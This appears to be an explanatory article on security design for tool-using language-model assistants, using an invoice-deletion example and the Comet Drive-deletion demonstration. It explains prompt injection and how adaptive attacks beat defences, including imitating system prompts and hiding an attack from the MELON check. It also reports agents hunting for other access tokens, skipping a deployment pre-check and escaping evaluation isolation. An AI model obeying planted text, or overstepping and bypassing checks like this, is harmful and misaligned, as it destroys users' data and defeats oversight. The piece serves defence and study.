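# Security design for language-model assistants that can delete files and send email

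## What changes when a language model can act on a computer

A language-model assistant is software that takes requests in ordinary language and carries them out by operating a computer. It can search folders, delete files, send email and start other programs. It combines a language model, which is a statistical program that continues text, with ordinary software that gives the model tools and executes the actions it proposes. Much of the literature calls this an "agent". *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes AI models that call tools in a loop on a person's behalf, for instance to find mentions of an event in recent emails and save a summary to a text file.

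Security design for such assistants means arranging the surrounding software and operating system to limit the harm from a misread sentence, an overambitious plan or a stranger's message. Operating-system researchers worked out many of the ideas in the 1960s and 1970s, when several people's programs had to share one machine. The new part is that a language model chooses the actions. When a chatbot without tools produces a wrong answer, a person still has to read it and act on it, but an assistant with tools can act on its own error before anyone reviews it.

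### From a sentence to a changed disk

This example and its figures are invented. A user types "delete the duplicate invoices in Downloads and email Dana a summary". The user's account holds 84,000 files. Downloads contains 1,240 of them, including 37 duplicates, which are surplus copies of invoices also saved there under another name. The inbox contains one unread email, in which a stranger asks for the separate Invoices folder to be cleared and for the summary to be copied to an outside address.

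The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, combines the user's request with the vendor's instructions, a description of each tool and the conversation so far, and passes the combined text to the model. The model outputs only more text, so no file has changed yet. Developers train models to write some of that text as tool calls, a fixed format that names a tool and gives its arguments. The first tool call here would probably request a listing of Downloads. The harness recognises the format, runs the matching function and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Over several more rounds, the model compares files, looks up Dana's address in the mailbox, deletes files, writes the summary and sends it. Each result becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next action. The search for Dana's address may also return the stranger's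 unread email, which can then affect how the model carries out a request about files.

Suppose the model now writes a tool call to delete `/home/user/Downloads/invoice-0412 (1).pdf`. Depending on the design, the harness either calls a deletion function in its own code or passes a command line to a shell. A shell is a program that reads typed commands, expands patterns such as `*.pdf` into lists of file names, and starts the programs named in the command. Both routes end in a system call, which is a request from a running program to the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls access to the disk and the network. On Linux and macOS, the usual system call for deleting a file is `unlink`. The kernel finds the file, checks permissions and removes the name from the folder. It frees the file's space for reuse once no other name or running program refers to the file. The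 file does not go to the desktop trash, because graphical file managers put files there by moving them, and `unlink` only removes the name.

To send the summary to Dana, the harness instead opens a network connection to the mail provider and submits the message with a credential. At the kernel level, this is normally a stream of encrypted bytes with no visible recipient. The provider's server checks the credential, accepts the message and relays it to Dana's server. After that, the user has no reliable way to get it back.

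The model does most of the interpretation in this chain when it turns the sentence into tool calls. The later steps carry out those calls literally, so the kernel deletes the file named in a call even if it is the wrong file.

### Whose authority the computer checks

The operating system labels every process (a running program) with a user account, normally that of the person who started it. Processes pass this label on to any processes they start. Each file has an owner and a set of permissions that determine who may read, write or execute it. When a process opens a file, the kernel checks the process's label against these permissions. On Unix-like systems, deleting a file requires permission to change the folder that contains it, rather than permission to write to the file, so marking an invoice read-only does not prevent a user's own programs from deleting it.

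Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this kind of power ambient authority, authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user", where the "user" is the program making the request. Their example is the Unix call `open()`. A program supplies a file name but no credential, and the kernel allows or refuses the request according to the account the program runs under. An assistant that runs under the user's account can therefore read, overwrite or delete practically all 84,000 files throughout the invoice job, because the kernel's check doesn't take the task into account.

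Miller and colleagues knew of no system built on access lists that gave individual processes their own access rights. Phones have since moved partway toward this. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that Android keeps third-party apps from directly accessing parts of the file system that other apps own. On a desktop computer, a program started from a terminal can still generally access everything the user's account can, although some systems ask the user before letting it into a few folders.

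Programs already had more authority than they needed before language models could act on computers. Miller and Shapiro point out in *Paradigm Regained* that Solitaire needs a window, some mouse clicks and perhaps one file for a saved game, yet it "runs with all of your authority", which is enough to search the user's email and sell what it finds. Solitaire mostly leaves that extra authority unused. Its code contains no routine for deleting tax records, and an attacker who wanted to delete them through Solitaire would first have to find an exploitable bug or corrupt the program. An assistant's deletion tool, in the simplest design, accepts any path the model writes, so one mistaken line of text can delete them even when every component is working as its programmers intended.

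Limiting an assistant's authority is hard, as Miller and Shapiro show with two shell commands that both copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the shell passes two names to the program `cp`, which needs the right to open any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens the two files itself and passes them to `cat` already open, so `cat` could do its job with no other access. An assistant that receives paths from a model needs the same broad access as `cp`. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro (2005), in *The Structure of Authority*, add that nobody can tell how much authority a program needs until a request arrives, so people grant enough for any request it might get. For a program that accepts any English sentence, that means authority to do almost anything.

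The kernel's file permissions don't cover mail stored at a provider, so access to it must be controlled separately. Programs used to ask for the user's password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), lists the problems with this: a break-in at any one program exposes the password and all the data it protects, and the user can revoke one program's access only by changing the password, which revokes access for all of them. OAuth replaces password sharing with delegated access. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes an approval step between the account's owner and the service, after which the program has limited access on the owner's behalf. The program holds an access token, a credential that represents specific rights for a specific period.

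A token is much better than a password, but it has the same problem within its limits. A token that allows sending mail ordinarily allows sending it to anybody, so it would be equally valid for the message to Dana and a copy to the outside address. Access to the disk can also give access to online accounts, because some of the 84,000 files probably hold browser sessions, saved tokens or server keys. Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, what a program may do directly, from authority, the effects it can bring about through other programs. In these terms, permission to read a key file can amount to authority over a distant server.

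### Three principles from 1975

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws. They presented the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. Three apply directly to the invoice job.

Under the principle of least privilege, every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves fewer programs to examine after a misuse. The invoice job requires reading up to 1,240 files, deleting 37 and sending one message to one address. The account has permission to delete about 2,270 files for each one the user wants deleted.

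Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder add that the system needs a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request. A desktop kernel checks each `unlink`, but it identifies the source only as the account, so it can't distinguish a deletion that stems from the user's sentence from one that stems from the stranger's email. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary treats the holder of authorisations as the unit of accountability, and by that definition the user cleared the Invoices folder.

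Separation of privilege means requiring two keys, held by different parties, to open a lock, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what it protects. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way. In an assistant, the model could propose a deletion, but something the model cannot influence would have to approve it. Under ambient authority, any tool call the model writes takes effect without this second approval.

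### The trusted computing base

A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for its protection to hold. "Trusted" means that the system's security depends on these parts, whether or not they are reliable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the security policy and the reference monitor, which is the code that permits or rejects each action according to the policy. Designers try to keep this base small. Saltzer and Schroeder argue for this because mistakes that open unwanted access paths don't show up in normal use, so someone has to find them by inspecting the mechanism line by line.

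A program must also be unable to alter the trusted computing base that restrains it, and ambient authority makes that easy to get wrong. Christodorescu and colleagues recount an attack on Amp, a coding assistant from the company Sourcegraph. Amp could edit its own settings file, which listed the commands it could run automatically. Text planted by an attacker led Amp to add commands to that list, and the attacker's code then ran on the programmer's machine.

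In a simple assistant, the model itself belongs to the trusted computing base, whether or not anyone decided to put it there. If nothing else protects the Invoices folder from the stranger's email, security depends on the model's trained tendency to disregard such emails. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that a model is a poor fit for this role, and they compare it with the no-execute bit, which marks a region of memory as data so that the processor never runs the contents as instructions. Other defences rely on that guarantee and would be of little use if the bit worked only most of the time.

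Their argument has three parts. First, a monitor that refuses 99% of forbidden requests lets 1% through. If attempts were independent, at least one in a hundred attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Second, engineers can formally verify some conventional components, but nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy. Third, attackers do not choose their inputs at random. A model works internally on continuous numerical representations, and attackers can use search and optimisation to find inputs that look harmless but cause a violation. Switching off random sampling would make the model produce the same output each time it received the same input, but would not protect against inputs nobody has tried before.

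Conventional trusted components fail too, of course. Saltzer and Schroeder reported that penetration exercises on many general-purpose systems had all found ways in. The difference, I think it is fair to say on their behalf, lies in what a repair achieves: 

once a programmer corrects a faulty check in a kernel, that check stays correct, whereas retraining a model lowers a failure rate without showing that it has reached zero.

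Christodorescu and colleagues call provable defences on such a base a challenging, "perhaps impossible" task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore moves the model outside the base. It argues that the surrounding system should treat the model as an operating system treats any process, assume it might request anything, and enforce limits outside the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, divides the layers similarly in its issue brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. The brief says that the model and the harness fail in ways that are hard to predict, while the execution environment and tool access are well suited to conventional, deterministic controls.

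Security still depends partly on the model, because something has to set the limits. A phone app's developer declares in advance what the app needs, but the invoice job has only the user's sentence. Ordinary code can refuse every deletion outside Downloads and establish that two files are identical byte for byte. But deciding whether a second scan of the same paper invoice counts as a duplicate takes interpretation, and no check on the folder will catch a wrong decision. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges more generally that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what the user meant.

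### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about the company's coding assistant, gives four reasons why an assistant might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, honest mistake, prompt injection and misalignment. In all four cases, the remedy at the moment of action is to block it, but the causes differ in how they arise and what warning signs precede the action.

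An overeager assistant understands the user's goal but goes further to reach it than the user would approve. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, an assistant met an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files and environment variables for other access tokens. In another, a pre-check stopped a software deployment, and the assistant tried again with an option that skipped the check. Such behaviour is hard to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving. In the invoice job, the assistant might delete 200 old installers along with the 37 duplicates because it assumed the user wanted a tidy folder.

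In an honest mistake, the assistant misjudges what an action will affect. For example, it might take a shared resource for a private test copy, or somebody else's branch of a code project for its own. A Downloads folder might synchronise with a colleague's computer, so that each deletion happens there too. The line between honest mistakes and overeagerness is not sharp. Anthropic's log includes the deletion of remote branches after a misinterpreted instruction, which sounds like a mistake, but Anthropic classes it as overeagerness. The article doesn't give the number of sessions without incidents, so it shows that they happen but gives little indication of how often.

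Anthropic's canonical case of misalignment is a model pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, but its article predates the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations, running with reduced model-level safeguards, got around their isolation through shared infrastructure, and they compromised systems at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is debatable whether the agents were pursuing a goal of their own or an assigned goal without restraint, but the distinction matters less for the design of the surrounding system because the isolation failed either way.

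Of the four causes, only prompt injection needs an outsider. Someone plants instructions in material that the assistant will read, and the model acts on them. It is also the only cause that reliably leaves hostile text for a filter to look for. In the invoice job, that text is the stranger's email, which contains instructions to clear a folder and copy a message to another address. The assistant already has the authority to do both.

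## Crafted wording that an assistant mistakes for a command

The stranger's email in the invoice job is an attempt at prompt injection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines this as instructions placed in external content to make the model do something "the user did not ask for". Most published definitions clearly cover the email, but they differ on whether politer messages count. Those messages are also harder to defend against.

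### What counts as prompt injection

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines the attack as instructions in external content influencing the assistant even though their source has "no legitimate authority to direct the system". Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never has to talk to the assistant. In direct prompt injection, the hostile text comes from the user, such as a customer who tells a company's chatbot to disregard its instructions and explain how it sets prices.

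Greshake and colleagues described the indirect kind in 2023 and sorted attacks by how the text arrives. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) summarises their categories. In a passive attack, someone hides instructions in a web page and waits for an assistant to retrieve it. In an active attack, the attacker sends the instructions to a system that will process them automatically, as the stranger did by email. Attackers can also trick users into pasting the instructions in.

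The attacker's aim also varies. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between calling a tool the user never asked for and calling a legitimate tool with arguments the attacker chose. The stranger tries both. Nobody asked the assistant to delete the Invoices folder, whereas sending the summary is part of the job and only the extra address is wrong. Some attacks stay even closer to the task. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of planning notes for a 10 a.m. workshop, with an added instruction that makes the assistant announce it for 11. The equivalent in the invoice job would be a summary sent only to Dana but containing a false total.

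### Jailbreaks and honest mistakes

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", complained in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024) that people kept using it for jailbreaking. By his test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes, an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted and untrusted text. Usage is still inconsistent. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that two standard catalogues of attacks, from OWASP and MITRE, classify jailbreaking under prompt injection.

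A jailbreaking user is the adversary and usually asks for something the model should refuse from anybody, whereas the user in the invoice job is the victim. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little against the stranger in that job, because clearing a folder isn't harmful in itself and the model should do it if the folder's owner asks.

One way to tell a misreading of the user from an injection is to remove the stranger's email and run the job again. If the assistant still clears the wrong folder, it misread the user. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) describe a cooking assistant that should order ingredients but adds a new skillet to the cart because the recipe recommends a brand of pan. They call this task drift. It is overeagerness rather than injection, since the recipe contained no command. The distinction is slightly less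 clear when the message is innocent. If a colleague's note to somebody else mentions clearing out the Invoices folder and the assistant obeys it, nobody has attacked anything, but the mechanism and the lost files are the same as in an injection.

### Why SQL injection has a cure

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection. SQL is a language programs use to query databases. A poorly written accounting program might build a query by pasting a supplier's name, exactly as typed, between two quotation marks. If the typed text contains a quotation mark, the database treats that mark as the end of the name and the rest of the text as part of the command.

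Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and the supplier's name fills the blank as a value. The database handles the value separately from the command, so nothing in the name can change what the command does.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that the shared name suggests the same fix will work for both. David C writes that a language model has no equivalent of a database's distinction between commands and values, because "there is only ever 'next token'". *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) similarly contrasts ordinary injection, which exploits a parser's failure to separate code from data, with prompt injection, where nobody has defined that separation for the model.

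### One stream of tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a model handles as a number. The harness sends the model everything it assembles as one sequence of tokens, so the model processes the user's sentence about duplicates and the stranger's sentence about the Invoices folder using the same calculations.

Developers use role tags to mark which text comes from the user and which comes from a tool, and they train the model to give tool output less authority. But the tags are also tokens in the sequence. Their effect depends on what the model has learned, and no parser enforces the boundary.

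Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much role tags affect which role a model internally assigns to text. They trained a probe, a small classifier that works on a model's internal activations, on identical web text inside different role tags, so that it could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening on gpt-oss-20b, a model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the probe gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. With no tags, the average was 83%. When they tagged the whole conversation as the user's words, the average was again 85%, and the probability that the reasoning came from the user was only 2%, so the writing style had outweighed the tag.

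Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern on several models for text in a user's style inside tool output, which is where an instruction in an email would appear. A probe shows what a simple classifier can extract from a model's activations, which may not be what drives the model's behaviour. But attacks succeeded much more often where the probe measured more confusion, so the measurement probably captures part of the cause.

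### Hardy's compiler

Programs were using their authority for the wrong person long before language models existed. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there ran a compiler and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its home directory, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the billing records. One day a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

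Nobody had broken in, and the code that wrote the output was correct. Hardy traces the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own licence. The compiler had no way to specify which one the operating system should apply to a given file. The user named a file they had no right to, and the compiler wrote to it under its own licence.

| | Tymshare's compiler | The invoice job |
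|---|---|---|
| Deputy | The compiler | The assistant |
| Person without the authority | A user who may not write to the billing file | The stranger |
| What that person supplies | A file name | An email that names a folder and an address |
| Authority the deputy adds | Its licence to write in SYSX | The user's account and mail token |
| What the system checks | Whether the compiler may write there | Whether the account may delete and the token may send |
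| Loss | The billing records | The Invoices folder and a copy of the summary |

Hardy's remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. Users could then direct debugging output only to files they had the right to write to. This fully solves the compiler's problem, because the user's request was clear and only the choice of whose authority to use was not. An assistant can also mistake a stranger's text for the user's request. If the user gives it a capability for Downloads so it can remove duplicates, it could still use that capability to delete any files there that the stranger mentioned.

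David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He doubts that anyone can eliminate the confusion, so he advises designers to reduce its likelihood and impact. Siu and colleagues use "confused deputy" more narrowly, for an authenticated user who gets an assistant to fetch information that the user isn't allowed to see, such as an employee who asks for everyone's salary. They classify a stranger's crafted email as indirect injection, although Hardy's account of the confused deputy covers both cases.

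### The Comet demonstration

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with a built-in assistant. *From Inbox to Wipeout* (Rousseau, 2025) describes a demonstration in which a user made an ordinary request, "Please check my email and complete all my recent organization tasks." The assistant had access to Gmail and to Google Drive, where it could move, rename and delete files. The inbox contained a message written as if by a friendly colleague, with a numbered list of chores that included deleting loose files and files of certain types. Comet worked through the list and moved the user's files to the trash without asking for confirmation.

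Rousseau works for Straiker, which sells security products for AI agents. Her demonstration shows that an assistant can mistake an email's wording for a command, but her post gives no success rate. She credits the email's polite tone and orderly steps but reports no comparison with a blunter version, so it is unclear why the email worked. The academic study she cites on politeness measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

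The Hacker News, a security news site, reported that the attack "neither relies on a jailbreak nor a prompt injection". But Straiker captioned one of the screenshots in its post a "hidden prompt injection" and denied only that the attack needed "jailbreak slang or obvious adversarial prompts". The site is right about the jailbreak, since nobody tried to get past the model's refusals. Its claim about prompt injection needs closer examination, because the user did ask for the tasks in the mailbox.

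*Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a monitor whose instructions define an injection as text that is not ordinary content of its type and that addresses the AI agent. Under this definition, a list of chores emailed by an apparent colleague is not an injection, because it is ordinary email and addresses a person. But the classification then depends on how well the attacker writes. An attacker could rephrase an injection as ordinary office email so that it no longer met the definition, and the assistant would still move the files to the trash.

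Siu and colleagues set two conditions for indirect injection: the instruction comes from an unauthenticated source, and the resulting action does not serve the user's objective. The second condition protects useful instructions. A recipe website is an unauthenticated source, but if the user has said to follow the recipe, setting the oven to 350°F serves the user's objective. Whether the Comet case counts as injection therefore depends on how one states the objective. Deleting loose files serves "do whatever organisation tasks the inbox contains" but not "do the tasks I actually have".

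Their framework is also inconsistent on this point. In one of their examples, text on a recipe website selects the payment card for a grocery order. They count this as a violation even though the purchase serves the user's objective, because only the user may choose the card. Yet their formal rule for a secure action requires, among other things, that the action serve the objective, and that the source be authenticated *or* the action serve the objective. With A for "serves the objective" and B for "authenticated source", that is A ∧ (B ∨ A), which reduces to A, so the source of an instruction makes no difference. The rule would allow the website's choice of card unless their separate condition on data flows stopped it, and it would allow Comet's deletions under the broad reading of the request. To repair the rule, they would have to name some resources that outsiders may not control, whatever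 the purpose. A person's stored files would be an obvious candidate.

A user who types the Comet request has arguably delegated authority to whoever writes to the inbox, because the request gives those people a real choice about what the assistant does. Ma and colleagues sort requests by how much they leave open. A request can give the action and all its details, give the action but leave the details to be found in a document, or name no action and defer to whatever the content says. The Comet request is close to the last kind, which they call action-open, and they found that attacks succeeded much more often against requests of that kind.

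But "my recent organization tasks" presupposes tasks that the user already has. The assistant can find evidence of them in the inbox, but an email doesn't create a task just by mentioning one. On the broad reading, anyone who knows the user's address could have files deleted from the user's Drive, and hardly any user would agree to that if asked. It is more sensible to read the request as delegating the work of finding and interpreting existing tasks. On that reading, Comet's deletions were an indirect prompt injection under the definition based on authority, and the news site was wrong on that half of its claim. However, this verdict rests on an intention the user never typed, so the harness has no record of it.

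### Can a filter on wording settle such cases?

A designer might hope to avoid the question by screening incoming text. The argument that this cannot work has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A filter on wording receives only the text, so it must give the same verdict each time the same text arrives.
2. Some sentences are legitimate from one sender and hostile from another. A request to delete old archives is housekeeping from the colleague who runs the project and sabotage from a stranger.
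3. An attacker can write any sentence that a legitimate sender could write.
4. For every such sentence, therefore, the filter either lets the attack through or blocks the colleague.

The premises are hard to dispute, but the conclusion covers only sentences that have both uses. A filter can still catch text that no honest sender would write.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested 4,200 pairs of professional emails that differed in a single clause. One version claimed the assistant already had authority to act, for example under company policy. The other made a neutral request, such as saying that an automated reply would be fine. Two injection classifiers from Meta, given only the email, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Neither version contained the kind of text that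 such classifiers learn to find, so the low scores are weaker evidence against them than they appear. A test with a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, is more relevant to Comet. The model replied to about half of the emails when the user had asked only for a summary, and to over 97% when the user had asked for replies. Claiming authority changed the reply rate for summary requests by only about four percentage points. Whether a reply was appropriate depended on the user's request, which a filter on the email doesn't receive.

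Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian go further, arguing informally that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. They start from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges a flow of information by the norms for its sender, receiver, subject, type and conditions of transmission. An attacker can make a false claim about any of these that would justify the action if true. For example, an attacker requesting a refund might claim that the head of department has approved it. An assistant that rejects all such claims will also reject true ones. Even an assistant that correctly identifies the sender and all the other particulars can be misled by a false appeal to the user's interests, such as a warning that an important client is about to leave.

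This broader argument needs an extra premise, namely that the assistant cannot check the claim before it acts.

### Provenance and scope of change

Software can often check a message's claims about who sent or approved it. The department head's approval may be recorded in a system that the assistant can query, and a mail server can verify a signature from the domain that sent a message. Software that has this information, along with the user's request, can treat two identical sentences differently. Christodorescu and colleagues accordingly distinguish injection from welcome guidance by the source of the text that triggered a change in the task and the scope of that change. In their example, a user asks for a summary of one issue in a software project. The assistant finds that the issue depends on another and summarises both. Text that the user didn't write has altered the task, but only by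 adding a little more reading.

The Comet email came from an unverified sender, and its vague request led to deletions across a whole Drive. Either fact would have justified the assistant stopping to ask.

Both tests are hard to apply. Christodorescu and colleagues concede that provenance is hard to establish for an assistant, whereas a browser usually loads a script from an explicit address. A thief may control a real colleague's account, or the colleague may forward hostile text without realizing it. Judging scope requires a baseline, and a user who names no action provides little basis for one. Small changes are also hard to catch by checking scope, since replacing Dana's address with another leaves the task looking the same. Gong and colleagues found models more susceptible to attacks close to the legitimate task than to a baseline of unrelated attacks.

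Assistants need many of the instructions they find in content, so a defence can't simply ignore them all. Some are in tool documentation, and others are in skills, which are packages of instructions that users install to teach an assistant a new kind of work. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites a survey of 142,836 published skills in which 17,822 referred to untrusted external sources for further instructions. Li and Wen (2026), in *AgentDyn*, criticise earlier security benchmarks for containing no helpful instructions from third parties. A defence that discards all outside guidance does not lower its score on such a benchmark by doing so.

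David C passes on a blunter rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, Comet would have lost the ability to delete files once it opened a stranger's email, and no software would have had to judge the email's wording. A real colleague's request to clean up a shared folder would also fail, unless that colleague already had the right to delete things there. Enforcing the rule requires tracking which text has influenced which action, which is a separate design problem.

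### The comparison with social engineering

OpenAI likens these attacks to social engineering, the manipulation of people into handing over money, access or secrets. It says early injections could be as simple as a direct command to AI agents placed in a Wikipedia article. As models became less vulnerable to those, attackers began adding a plausible business context and false claims of authorisation. A filter then has to detect a lie, often without the information needed to recognise it.

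OpenAI compares defending an assistant to managing a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The worker acts for the company but deals with outsiders, some of whom lie or make threats. A sensible company expects the worker to be fooled or pressured sometimes, so its software caps refunds and flags suspicious messages. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human in the assistant's position would face, and building those. The comparison fits the Comet email well, since the same message might work on a new office junior.

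Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (January 2026), published two months before OpenAI's post, gives reasons to doubt how far the likeness goes. People weigh who is asking and what is normal in their job, and they tend to pause when something feels off. Schneier and Raghavan argue that models lack this "interruption reflex" and are "far more gullible than people". Their evidence is mostly anecdotal, and they say nobody knows how much of the weakness is inherent and how much comes from training.

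Ye and colleagues gave models text that imitated the models' own reasoning, and absurd justifications worked about as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%). Rewriting the text to remove the imitated style, while keeping the argument, cut success from 61% to 10%. The models seem to have mistaken who was talking, in which case the quality of the argument hardly matters. Attackers can also submit one version after another and keep those that work. Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who does this, which is realistic against a system that thousands of people use in identical form.

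OpenAI's advice to limit what a deceived assistant can do still holds, because an assistant that is easier to deceive than a human clerk needs tighter limits. But controls designed for people are an uncertain guide to what those limits should be. A cap on refunds limits the company's loss because every pound is worth the same. Files differ in value, so a cap of 37 deletions in the invoice job would still let the stranger choose which 37 files to destroy.

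## How far models and filters resist crafted input

The stranger's email does no harm if the model reads it and carries on deleting duplicates. Developers try to achieve this in four ways: they train models to rank instructions by source, they mark untrusted text, they train models against attackers, and they put detectors in front of the model. All four can lower the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the assistant does what the attacker wanted. The size of the reduction depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries.

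Many developers of defences measure attack success rates with static attacks, a fixed list of hostile texts that often worked on earlier models. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and keeps changing the text until something works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tried adaptive attacks on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their automated attackers proposed texts, scored the target's responses, kept the best texts and used them to write more. They also ran an online contest with over 500 participants. Most of the twelve defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

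### Ranking instructions by source

Models can be trained to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the vendor's instructions above the user's and the user's above tool output. The training examples contain conflicting instructions from different sources, and the model is rewarded for following the higher-ranked source. An email from a stranger counts as tool output, so the model should ignore any instruction in it to clear a folder.

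This assumes the attacker can't pass for a higher-ranked source. Ye and colleagues' probe gave reason to doubt that, since writing style could outweigh role tags. Nasr and colleagues found a similar weakness in StruQ, a method that trains a model to take instructions from one part of the prompt and treat the rest as data. Their attacking model could add text only to the data part. Its text mostly imitated a system prompt, and the attack succeeded in every case they tested. The goal was only to make the target model print a set phrase, which is probably easier than getting it to delete a folder.

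### Marking untrusted text

An easier method is to change the text around the email rather than the model. In Spotlighting, the harness uses special delimiters to separate trusted text from the rest and tells the model to attend to the trusted part. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request, such as "delete the duplicate invoices", after the untrusted text.

Both methods rest on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the model from the user's task. But an attacker can present the harmful step as part of the task. In one successful attack, the planted text described a credential check that the assistant had to complete first, and the check was to invite an outsider to the company's chat workspace. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tool-using tasks, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search succeeded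 more than 95% of the time against both.

A plain written policy can also work well against fixed attacks. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a policy of a few lines in the harness's instructions, under which tool output may supply values for the next step, such as a file path, but not instructions. Reflection planted one fixed message in 949 test episodes, and the policy cut the message's success rate against Beam from 3.1% to 0.3%. The policy also lowered Beam's completion rate on ordinary tasks by one percentage point.

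Reflection also commissioned the security firm Gray Swan to attack Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that gets up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but in several categories, including prompt injection, Shade found a working attack in most scenarios. Gray Swan ran the injection tests in other harnesses, so they don't show how well Reflection's policy would have worked.

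### Training against attackers

Developers can also collect attacks and train a model to ignore them. AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model fine-tuned this way, but Nasr and colleagues raised the attack success rate to 96%. Training on a fixed collection relies on future attacks resembling past ones, and attackers have a strong incentive to devise different ones.

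Nasr and colleagues point to experience with image classifiers, where adversarial training gave meaningful protection only when it generated new attacks throughout training, against the current version of the model. Even then, it protected only against the kinds of attack it had generated.

Automated attackers such as OpenAI's GPT-Red can generate many new attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. In OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks, the average success rate was 3.77%, about 75 times as high. Results against a developer's own attacker should be read with some caution, because the developer can fix the weaknesses that attacker finds and still miss ones that another would find.

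### Detectors

A detector is a separate classifier that reads the email before the main model does and withholds it if it looks like an attack. It's easy to add because the main model needs no retraining, but it relies on attacks looking different from ordinary mail. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors, most of them small language models fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks. Adaptive search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. One text that got through looked like an office notice. It said that under a new policy, staff had to log each rescheduled meeting by deleting a tracking file, and it gave the file's number.

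The search had an advantage over the stranger because it received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. But an attacker can get the same scores by running a copy of the detector if it is publicly available. The human contestants had only limited feedback and still produced hundreds of successful attacks on the detectors. If a stricter detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, a user who receives 100 harmless messages a day would lose about one a day.

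Other detectors use more than the wording of the input. TaskTracker classifies the model's internal activations. It was one of the defences in an email-assistant contest described in Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025). MELON runs the job twice, and the second time it replaces the user's request with an instruction to summarise the tool outputs. If the same tool call appears in both runs, MELON treats it as caused by the tool outputs rather than the user's request. Nasr and colleagues' attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the second run. With that knowledge, the attacker added a condition to the planted text that switched the attack off during summaries, and the success rate rose to 95%.

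Safeguards around the model are still worth having. In Anthropic's browser tests, which gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment, improved safeguards lowered the share of attacks that succeeded against its model Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. Nasr and colleagues also recommend detectors, which stop unsophisticated attacks, as a limited part of a broader defence.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

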